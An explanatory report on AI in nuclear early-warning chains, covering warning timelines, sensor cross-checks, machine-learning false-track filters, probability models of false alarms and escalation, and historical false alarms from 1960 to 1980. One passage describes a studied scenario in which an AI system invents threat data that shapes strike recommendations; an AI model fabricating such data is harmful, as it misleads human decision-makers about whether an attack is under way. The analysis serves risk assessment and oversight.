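# Automated responses to ambiguous warnings from AI-enabled early-warning systems

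## How a warning travels from sensor to decision-maker, and where AI enters

An early-warning system consists of the sensors, software and staff that detect a possible attack and report it to the people who decide how to respond. An alert is a report that an attack or threat may be under way. A false alarm is an alert with no attack behind it, and a missed attack is a real attack that produces no alert in time. The largest early-warning systems date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union built networks of satellites and radars to detect nuclear missiles in flight. Air-defence crews use smaller systems to detect aircraft, drones and short-range missiles.

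Both kinds of system have long used computers. Machine learning, in which software learns from past examples to classify new signals, is a more recent addition, and some programmes would also let software act on the alert. The people who receive an alert may have only minutes or seconds to act, and often they cannot confirm it. How do they respond to such a warning? Does automating the response make a false alarm more likely to start or widen a conflict? Which checks and delays help?

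### From launch to decision

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs a detailed public timetable of the American nuclear warning chain during a Russian attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, persistently criticized how quickly the system could fire.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket's exhaust |
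| 4 | Duty teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; duty teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
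| 17–20 | The president gives an order; the Pentagon checks the president's identity and transmits it |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose sensors together cover the whole Earth. They detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, so they can follow it only while its engines burn, which Blair puts at four to seven minutes. Ground stations process the data and send the result to several command centres at once. These include NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace command in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear forces from Nebraska; and the command centre at the Pentagon (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). Duty teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then judge what the launch is and where it is heading. The Soviet officer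 Stanislav Petrov made a similar judgement in 1983, when he reported a satellite alert as false.

Five large ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, send out radio waves and measure the echo from the missile itself. Knight-Boyle puts their range at 3,000 miles and says they first detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. Computers combine the radar and satellite data, which engineers call data fusion. Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must both indicate an attack; the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives radar and infrared satellites as the example. Solar glare can look like a rocket's heat to an infrared satellite but produces no radar echo, so agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than either alone.

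On Blair's timetable, the president's briefing starts at about the moment of first radar contact, so any assessment before then relies on satellites and whatever intelligence is available. Published estimates of how long the president has to decide vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces gives less than ten minutes. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three at best, once officers have established that the attack is real. Much of the difference probably reflects when the count starts. If radar confirmation arrives between minutes 10 and 15 and the president must decide by minute 17, waiting for confirmation leaves two to seven minutes. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes instead of the usual 30, before this timetable reaches a decision.

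The process is hurried to allow for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded, so that the attack cannot destroy land-based missiles in their silos. American experts disagreed about it early on. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the science adviser Richard Garwin thought it could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official under Reagan, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. Knight-Boyle notes that the president is free to wait for the warheads to land, but that time pressure may lead to an order before the ground radars have reported. Lewis writes that nobody can countermand the order once it has gone out.

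### What makes an alert ambiguous

STRATCOM's rules allow for some reports being wrong. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction on missile warning, which the command released in redacted form and may since have replaced. The instruction divides the work into detection (picking out a launch from background noise), discrimination (working out whether the launch threatens American interests) and notification (passing the result to command centres). In each role, performance trades off against the rate of anomalous reports. Staff can adjust the balance, but they can never eliminate anomalous reports. For example, lowering the detection threshold, the signal strength at which a system raises an alert, catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

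The right balance between speed and certainty depends on what people will do with the alert. For short-range missiles in a war zone, American commanders have adopted "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty and accepts more false reports. Soldiers who take cover because of a false report lose a few minutes. For strategic warning, which informs nuclear decisions, the instruction requires reports to be both timely and unambiguous, although meeting one requirement makes it harder to meet the other.

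Some alerts are ambiguous because the signal is weak. Hayes's document lists aurora, solar glare and interference as background from which a launch has to stand out. Other alerts are ambiguous because the object is unfamiliar, such as a satellite with some of the characteristics of a missile. A second sensor of a different type will often settle such cases. It also helps when one sensor is faulty, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. Deliberate deception is harder to catch because an adversary can target several sources at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, expects adversaries to try this and describes disinformation, written by language models, that would manipulate the indicators on which strategic warning depends.

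A real launch with an unclear purpose is a different problem, because every sensor may be working properly. On 6 July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched ballistic missile and reportedly gave the United States little advance notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Infrared and radar sensors can both detect such a launch, but dual phenomenology then confirms only that a missile is in the air. The missile's path will narrow the possibilities over the following minutes. Agahi doubts that AI can resolve the remaining uncertainty, because telling a threat from a test takes political and military context that the software may lack.

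### Which steps a machine can take over

Automation can enter this chain at four points. Detection turns a signal into a report that something has happened, and assessment works out what happened and how much confidence the evidence deserves. Recommendation proposes what to do, and response is the action taken. In the American nuclear chain, machines do most of the detection, and the 2011 instruction allowed for a sensor system to release a notification to command centres by itself. Duty teams make the assessment with computer help, STRATCOM's commander makes the recommendation, and the president chooses the response.

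A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers an assessment or recommendation to a person who decides. An automated response is an action that an alert triggers without a new human decision, such as sounding a siren or launching a missile. Military writers distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who supervises the machine and can stop it from acting. If that person hesitates or is still reading the screen, the weapon fires with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop.

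Human approval also depends on reliable information. A president could comply with a rule requiring human approval and still authorize a strike based on a mistaken machine assessment. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) report a concern among advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient if new technologies make the information behind the decision unreliable.

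How much a wrong response matters depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it:

- **Raising readiness.** A commander can cancel it with another order. The adversary may have noticed, however, and raised its own readiness in the meantime.
- **Dispersing forces.** Aircraft and mobile launchers can return, but that takes time, and from outside the movement can look like preparation for an attack. Bombers leave the most room for second thoughts: on Blair's timetable, those based in the United States begin firing only eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch.
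- **Firing interceptors.** A crew has seconds at most to abort the shot. Against an empty patch of sky the cost is a scarce missile; against an airliner it is everyone on board.
- **Retaliating with ballistic missiles.** Nothing can undo this. Land-based missiles leave their silos within about ten minutes of the president's order.

The same doubtful alert might therefore justify an automatic call for crews to man their posts and come nowhere near justifying a launch.

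### AI in missile warning so far

The best-documented project concerns the SBIRS satellites. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article from the US Space Force's procurement command, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Nearly all of these are false tracks, apparent missile paths that staff must examine and dismiss. The figures imply five or six real missile events a month, which need not be attacks on the United States.

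The arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman has been developing software that learns from real-world data to separate real tracks from false ones by features such as speed and altitude. Sodders reports that in a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the method removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. At that rate, about 1,300 false tracks would remain from the monthly total, or 240 for each real one. The share of real tracks the software discards matters more than the 80 per cent, because its worst failure would be to discard a real missile. Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the trial, so that share is hard to judge. If the mix resembled ordinary operations, only about 83 were real, and a filter that lost none of 83 could still have a true loss rate of up to about 3.5 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence).

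What the software does with a track it judges false also matters. Sodders says the aim is to reduce the number of false events that operators have to look at. In January 2024, Northrop director John Stengel told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET that the system would still show operators the doubtful track and leave the decision to them. If the software hides the track, nobody can catch its mistake. If it only labels the track, the outcome depends on how operators treat the label. They may rely on it more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject a correct label in favour of their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Northrop planned to deliver the software in early 2025, but in November 2026 Agahi still described its benefits in the conditional.

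In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, sought bids for a broader system. The *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is meant to combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into a continuous picture of space and missile threats, displaying new data within five seconds of its arrival, and preferably within two. Its alerts must carry confidence scores, and the software must show its reasoning and the origin of its data. The unit wants the alerts to serve an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or a fully automated workflow, with direct machine-to-machine links to command-and-control systems. A single product would cover detection and assessment and could also trigger a response. If the same program interprets both the infrared and the radar data, an error in that program can make two independent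 sensors appear to agree. The project is at an early stage, as bids closed on 24 September, and its stated subject is missile and space threats in general, with no specific mention of nuclear command.

Plans to automate the response itself are most advanced in missile defence. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the interest in AI to a chronic shortage of interceptors, which forces crews to decide quickly where to use them. It also reports that Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026 to bring AI into air and missile defence. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior officers expect AI to play a key role in command and control for Golden Dome, the planned shield over the American homeland. ExecutiveBiz's *How AI Is Revolutionizing Defense*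 (2025) describes a more specific plan from Major General Frank Lozano, then in charge of the army's missile programmes, who expected to write in trigger points at which the software must hand a decision back to a person. Under that design, the software would settle ordinary cases and leave people the exceptions, which are likely to be the ambiguous ones.

Experts disagree about whether AI has reached nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, consider it highly likely that integration is under way. They cite STRATCOM's description of AI as central to modernisation, along with work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the American nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories. That work concerns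 research and model testing, so it is weak evidence about warning systems. Two months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3, and expected AI to influence it through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems. Part of the dispute is about which systems count as NC3. The Congressional Research Service includes SBIRS, and by that definition Northrop's filter brings machine learning into NC3 as soon as it enters service.

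Outsiders cannot check much of this. Quantitative data on NC3's performance remain classified, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, and the methods for assessing the reliability of AI within it are opaque. The details of the laboratories' work with AI companies are also secret. The public record contains a trial result for one filter and a list of requirements for a larger system, but no error rate for either in operational use.

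## What probability says about rare attacks and automatic responses

How seriously to take an alert depends on the accuracy of the sensors and on the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the alert. Nuclear attacks are so rare that even when a warning system is very accurate, almost all of its alerts can be false.

### How likely an alert is to be real

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an attack is under way once an alert has arrived. It divides the chance of a true alert by the chance of any alert, true or false. Suppose that over some period the chance of an attack is *A*, that the system detects a real attack with probability *D*, and that it raises *F* false alarms on average. Divide the period into *T* minutes. In any given minute the chance of a true alert is *AD*/*T* and the chance of a false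 alarm is very nearly *F*/*T*, so:

P(attack, given an alert) = (*AD*/*T*) ÷ (*AD*/*T* + *F*/*T*) = *AD* ÷ (*AD* + *F*)

*T* cancels, so the formula works for a year or a week, provided that *A* and *F* cover the same period.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent a year, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises two false alarms a year. Over 1,000 years, it would correctly report about one attack and raise 2,000 false alarms, so any single alert would have about a 0.05 per cent chance of being real.

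Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 5 per cent for one week. The system averages 0.0385 false alarms a week, so the probability that an alert is real is 0.0495 ÷ (0.0495 + 0.0385), or about 56 per cent. The sensors have not changed, but an alert that would almost certainly be false in peacetime is now more likely true than false. If engineers then cut false alarms tenfold, the probability rises to about 93 per cent. In peacetime, the same improvement raises it only from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. Better filtering therefore makes the most difference to the credibility of alerts in a crisis, when leaders are also most ready to act on them.

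The crisis result depends heavily on a guess about how likely an attack is that week. If two advisers see the same alert and both reason correctly, one who puts the chance of attack at 1 per cent should give the alert a 20 per cent chance of being real, while one who puts it at 20 per cent should give the alert an 84 per cent chance.

### How fewer false alarms can lead to more mistakes

The yearly rate of mistaken action equals the number of false alarms a year multiplied by the chance of acting on each one. Suppose the imaginary system produces two false alarms a year and its commanders would act on 1 per cent of them. They would act by mistake 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. Now suppose new software cuts false alarms to 0.2 a year, but commanders trust the rarer alerts more and would act on 20 per cent of them. The rate of mistaken action doubles to 0.04 a year, or once in 25 years,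 even though false alarms have fallen by 90 per cent.

A tenfold cut in false alarms reduces mistaken responses only if the chance of acting on each false alarm rises less than tenfold. Some rise is reasonable, since Bayes' rule makes each alert more credible when false alarms are rarer, but it becomes dangerous if trust grows faster than accuracy. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen with machine learning. Attacks almost never occur, so software that reports "no attack" is nearly always right, and operators may conclude that it is equally good at recognising a real attack. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites evidence from aviation, medicine and the nuclear field that experts check less for themselves when a system is highly accurate.

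An automated system acts on every alert. If there are two false alarms a year and commanders act on 1 per cent of them, false alarms would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.02 a year, for an automated system to match the commanders' rate of needless responses. That rate is one every 50 years, which is trivial for a siren but intolerable for a nuclear launch. An automated system also acts on every true alert, whereas commanders who dismiss 99 per cent of false alarms might dismiss a real attack as well.

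### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology, which requires both satellites and radar to detect an attack, reduces the number of false alarms that reach a decision-maker. If the satellites produce two false alarms a year and radar wrongly confirms 1 per cent of them, only 0.02 a year reach the decision-maker. But the rule also misses a few more attacks. If each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, the rule misses about 2 per cent.

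That calculation assumes the sensors rarely fail together. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, such as a fault in the computer that processes their data. All of those pass the check, along with 1 per cent of the rest, which gives 2 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01), or about 0.22 false alarms a year. That is eleven times the figure without shared causes. A flawless radar would reduce the rate only to 0.2, because the remaining errors arise outside the radar.

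| Illustrative system | False alarms a year | Chance an alert is real, peacetime | Chance an alert is real, crisis week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2 | 0.05% | 56% |
| One sensor, tenfold fewer false alarms | 0.2 | 0.5% | 93% |
| Two sensors, no shared causes | 0.02 | 5% | 99% |
| Two sensors, 10% shared causes | 0.22 | 0.4% | 92% |

In this example, agreement between two sensors with no shared causes of error is strong evidence of an attack, but attacks are so rare in peacetime that about 95 in 100 such alerts are still false.

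When two sensors both report an attack that isn't happening, coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. If each had one false alarm a year and each alarm lasted ten minutes, the two would overlap by chance about once in 26,000 years. The errors probably have a common cause. MIT researchers Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp give two examples in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. A training tape in 1979 and a failed chip in 1980 each made American screens show an apparent mass attack, and the tape even simulated the data needed to confirm the launches. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that Chinese interest in merging data from different types of sensor may undermine dual phenomenology in China.

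Crisis procedures can also weaken the check. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of NORAD's old formula, which gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already be positive, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. In the table, a crisis plus one sensor gives 56 per cent and a crisis plus two independent sensors gives 99 per cent, so treating tension as a substitute for a second sensor gives up most of the protection. Blair also reported that in a crisis NORAD would have counted the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

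### When waiting is worth the risk

People who receive an alert can sometimes wait for more evidence. Waiting does harm if the attack is real, and it prevents harm if the alert is false and the extra time reveals the error. For a commander who would otherwise act at once, waiting is the better choice when:

chance the alert is false × chance the wait exposes it × harm avoided > chance the alert is real × loss from delay

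Barrett and colleagues assume that the time staff take to resolve a single-sensor false alarm is exponentially distributed, with a most likely average of 3.5 minutes. With that average, the chance that a false alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/3.5), so a five-minute wait would expose 76 per cent of false alarms and a ten-minute wait would expose 94 per cent.

In the illustrative crisis week, when the alert is 56 per cent likely to be real, waiting is better if a mistaken response would do more than 1.7 times as much harm as the delay. At 93 per cent, a mistaken response would have to do 17 times as much harm as the delay. In peacetime, waiting is better unless the delay would do about 1,500 times as much harm as a mistaken response.

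For nuclear retaliation, the loss from delay is mainly the weapons destroyed before they can be fired. Montoya and Kemp estimated this loss by simulating four Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos, 10,000 times each, assuming that every Russian missile worked perfectly. About 205 American missiles survived the smallest attack and 102 the largest, and the United States would still have roughly 1,000 warheads on submarines. It would also have fewer targets, because many Russian silos would already be empty. If they are right, the loss is modest, while the harm on the other side of the inequality is a nuclear war begun by mistake. Launching early would also not reduce the number of warheads landing on the United States.

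But surviving missiles are useless if the attack kills the president or cuts communications before an order goes out. An adversary who expects its victim to wait might also be more tempted to strike, so a policy of waiting could do harm before any alert occurs. Falcone and colleagues propose reducing the risk that no order gets out by using a delayed order, which crews could carry out even if the president died and which the president could cancel if the warning proved false. Waiting would then be less harmful, so the rule would favour it in more cases.

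The benefit of waiting also depends on the kind of error. Staff can trace a faulty chip in minutes, but until a real missile lands, no sensor can show whether it carries an armed warhead.

Some alerts leave no time to wait. In their published appendix, Barrett and colleagues estimate that the most likely American decision time is about 20 minutes for land-based missiles, if one type of sensor is enough, and about three minutes for submarine-launched missiles. With an average resolution time of 3.5 minutes, 0.3 per cent of false alarms would still be unresolved in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. Russia's most likely decision time for submarine-launched missiles is effectively zero. In any of these cases, two extra minutes would cut the number of unresolved false alarms by about 44 per cent. This supports using automation for detection and assessment, and Horowitz, Scharre and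 Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expect well-designed systems to give decision-makers more time in this way.

For cheap, reversible steps the rule favours acting at once, unless an adversary is likely to notice and respond.

### When two automatic systems react to each other

Suppose two rival states, North and South, raise their readiness automatically after an alert. An alert in North has a probability *p* of causing a readiness measure that triggers an alert in South. An alert in South has a probability *r* of triggering a new one in North in the same way. After one false alarm in North, the expected number of alerts there, counting the first, is:

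1 + *pr* + (*pr*)² + (*pr*)³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *pr*)

| *p* | *r* | Expected alerts in North | Chance of at least five more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0006% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50 | 90% |

These numbers are again illustrative. The number of alerts grows faster as the probabilities approach 1. Moving both from 0.5 to 0.9 adds four alerts, and moving them from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 45. The second row shows that restraint on one side is enough to stop the exchange, because only the product of the two probabilities matters. North could therefore lower its own risk by making its readiness measures harder to mistake for an attack, even if South automated everything.

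The model could be too optimistic because it simplifies a real crisis. In the model, each alert triggers at most one on the other side, but a bomber fleet taking off might trigger several. If *p* and *r* are instead the average numbers of alerts that each alert triggers on the other side, the expected total has no limit once their product reaches one. The probabilities may also rise during the exchange, because each side sees the other preparing and thinks an attack is more likely. They could fall if staff grow sceptical after several alerts with no explosions.

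*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the extreme case a "flash war", a spiral of automated attacks and counter-attacks too fast for people to stop. It compares this to the 2010 Flash Crash, from which the stock market quickly recovered. Speed affects *p* and *r* by removing the time in which a person might break the chain, although it is not itself a term in the formula. The concern predates AI. According to a summary in The New York Review of Books, Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* warned that a nuclear alert might be impossible to limit once it had begun.

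Slower reactions do not always make an exchange between states safer. In Lewis Richardson's classic model of arms races, each state's hostility responds to the other's. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag between one side's action and the other's response, and treats that lag as a critical factor in instability. A state that reacts late may be responding to something its rival has already stopped doing. Extra time helps when staff use it to check the alert, but not when they still respond to old information.

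### Published estimates of accidental nuclear war

Analysts have applied this kind of reasoning to real warning systems since the 1980s. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four American policies, ranging from launching on warning to launching only after warheads had landed. For each policy, they proposed a way to calculate the probabilities of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond because the command system had failed or the attack had destroyed part of the forces. Their method treats the choice of policy as a trade-off between these two errors. They described their analysis of which forces would survive as very crude.

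Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's false-alarm data to study a long crisis in which both superpowers had adopted launch on warning. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur in about 50 per cent of such crises. They did not estimate how often such crises happen. If one happened every 50 years, their figure would imply a 1 per cent chance each year of such a false alarm during a crisis.

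Barrett and colleagues went further and estimated a yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war, meaning that the United States or Russia launches in the mistaken belief that the other has attacked. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and treated false alarms as random events with a constant average rate. An alert becomes a launch only if it passes through several stages:

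- **The false alarm occurs.** Its rate comes from American records for 1977 to 1983, and the model assumes the same rates for Russia and for later decades.
- **Officers pass it to the president.** In calm periods this normally requires two kinds of sensor. In a crisis one unresolved alert from a single sensor can be enough.
- **The leader decides to launch.** In a crisis the model allows any probability from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, because no past case seemed applicable.

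The most likely rate was one crisis every 50 years, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days. The computer drew 10,000 sets of inputs from the ranges and calculated the risk for each set. One version of the calculation allowed mistaken launches at any time, and a second allowed them only during crises.

| Yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
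|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% range | 0.0002–0.07 | 0.00001–0.05 |
| Median if both keep missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Median if both secretly lower their alert level half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The inputs imply that crises take up about 14 hours in an average year but contribute about half the risk in the first version. Moving submarines away would lengthen missile flights and so allow more time to decide. This would cut the median risk by two-thirds or more, even though it would not prevent any false alarms.

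The headline figure of 2 per cent a year deserves much less confidence than these comparisons. The top of its 90 per cent range is 350 times the bottom. The figure also depends on the probability that a leader would launch, and the only evidence for that in calm periods is a 1995 incident in which a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alert and the leadership did not launch. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every launch probability as equally likely, then updated on that single case. This gave an average launch probability of one in three for calm periods, compared with one in two for crises. If the true probability in calm periods were one in 100, the calm-period part of the risk would fall more than thirtyfold.

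The same statistical method estimates a higher risk from each false alarm when false alarms are rarer. If officers have handled 50 serious alerts without passing any of them to the president, it estimates a one in 52 chance that they will pass on the next. If they have handled only five, the estimate is one in seven. In the model, making false alarms rarer therefore brings only part of the expected benefit. The earlier example had a similar result because commanders acted more readily on rare alerts. Here, the estimate rises because the record of good handling is shorter, not because anyone behaves differently.

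The long absence of nuclear war does little to test the result. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only yearly probabilities above 8 per cent. If the true risk were 2 per cent a year, the chance of 37 years without such a war would still be about 47 per cent. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes more generally that such methods can contain large uncertainties and depend on their assumptions.

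Research that includes AI has so far done more to describe how failures could unfold than to estimate their probability. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) sketch an event tree, which follows an initial failure through each safeguard that might stop it. In their tree, an AI system invents threat data. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may check the original source. If both safeguards fail, the false data can shape recommendations for a strike. Saltini and Pan suggest that governments keep the total risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year; the mean estimate from 2013 is 200,000 times that limit.

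Their limit would be hard to meet even on generous assumptions. If one such failure occurs each year and three independent safeguards each miss it once in 100 times, the yearly risk is one in a million, ten times their limit. If 1 per cent of failures defeat all three safeguards through a shared cause, the yearly risk rises to about one in 100. Saltini and Pan accept that nobody may be able to calculate the risk with confidence, but argue that discovering this would at least show that a promise of human control is inadequate.

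*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also multiplies conditional probabilities, but along a chain from a regional war to a war between great powers. AI enters this chain partly through the testing of new military systems in conflict zones, so the model cannot be used to estimate how AI changes the risk from a false alarm. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends that American agencies agree on a standard method for assessing AI in nuclear command, including tests with operators who are tired or under pressure.

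### The inputs that nobody can measure

Governments can count their own false alarms, although Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD has released no figures since the mid-1980s. Other inputs would remain uncertain even with full access to secret records. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack, so the base rate is a matter of judgement, and in a crisis it can change within hours. A leader's readiness to launch is equally uncertain, since exercises cannot reproduce the belief that the warheads are real. The share of false alarms with a common cause is also hard to know, because engineers often discover a shared fault only after it has misled both sensors.

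With AI, planners must also estimate how often software would misjudge a real attack. Test flights and space launches supply some data, but a mass attack has never occurred. Falcone and colleagues point out that developers must therefore also use simulations built on intelligence about foreign missiles, and that software trained mostly on Russian and Chinese types might misclassify a new North Korean one. If two sides' systems interact, planners would also need the probability that the other side responds to their readiness measures, and the other side may not know that probability either.

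The last step of a nuclear launch is much easier to test. According to the Nautilus Institute, STRATCOM measures the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out.

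## Nuclear false alarms from 1960 to 1995

The best public count of doubtful nuclear alerts comes from a Senate inquiry into two American false alarms in June 1980. When a warning arrived, officers at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, discussed it on a conference call. More serious warnings brought in more senior people. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, gave these figures:

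| Conference call | Who joined | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 | 0 |

Routine calls were about events such as a natural heat source that resembled a rocket, or a change in a sensor's position. Calls rose from about four a day in 1979 to twelve a day in early 1980. Of the 147 possible threats in those eighteen months, about one in 37 led to a threat assessment. Some calls were about real missiles. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told President Carter that the Soviets conducted about 50 to 60 test launches a year. Duty officers dismissed most of them quickly, but a few worried SAC enough to alert bomber crews.

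The number of threat assessments is slightly uncertain. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists a fifth on 6 June 1980. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm below the threshold for a threat assessment, as does the Senate inquiry, so four is probably right. Threat assessments also occurred outside these two years. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined such calls from the White House. His *Daily Report Item* (1978) describes a seven-minute call in June 1978 over a computer mistake, the third threat assessment that year.

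At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar on the Oregon coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles offshore. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) recalled wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call. The officer considered doing so, but saw that no second radar had confirmed the track and held off as the predicted impact time passed. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, Odom (1979) thought it unlikely that the radar had detected an object falling from orbit, but Hart and Goldwater later attributed the warning to a falling rocket body.

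In March 1980, the Soviet navy fired four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands as training. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference call ended after five minutes, once officers knew the missiles had come down in Soviet territory. By then, SAC had changed its readiness and the president's airborne command post had begun to roll along the runway.

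### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a large missile attack. The radar was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which gave about 15 minutes' warning. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent more pulses. Equipment not designed for such late echoes can match the echo to a recent pulse and place the object much closer than it is.

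According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), the equipment put the certainty of attack at 99.9 per cent, and NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. He learned that Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, so an attack that day made little sense. NORAD had no infrared satellites in service to check the radar against, so its officers relied on political context, which the radar's computer did not have. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says they quickly understood that the report was false. Little is publicly known about what American forces did in the meantime.

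### Simulated missiles on live screens, 1979

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a mass Soviet attack. The count reached 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD had been using a simulated attack to test its computers, and the simulated data had entered the live warning display. Press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

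*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passes on Defence Secretary Harold Brown's account for the president. The computers sent the warning automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from some sensors. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but radars that were working normally detected none and the satellites showed no launches. So even if the simulation included its own supporting data, as Montoya and Kemp say, that data did not appear on the direct feeds.

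Officers judged the attack warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

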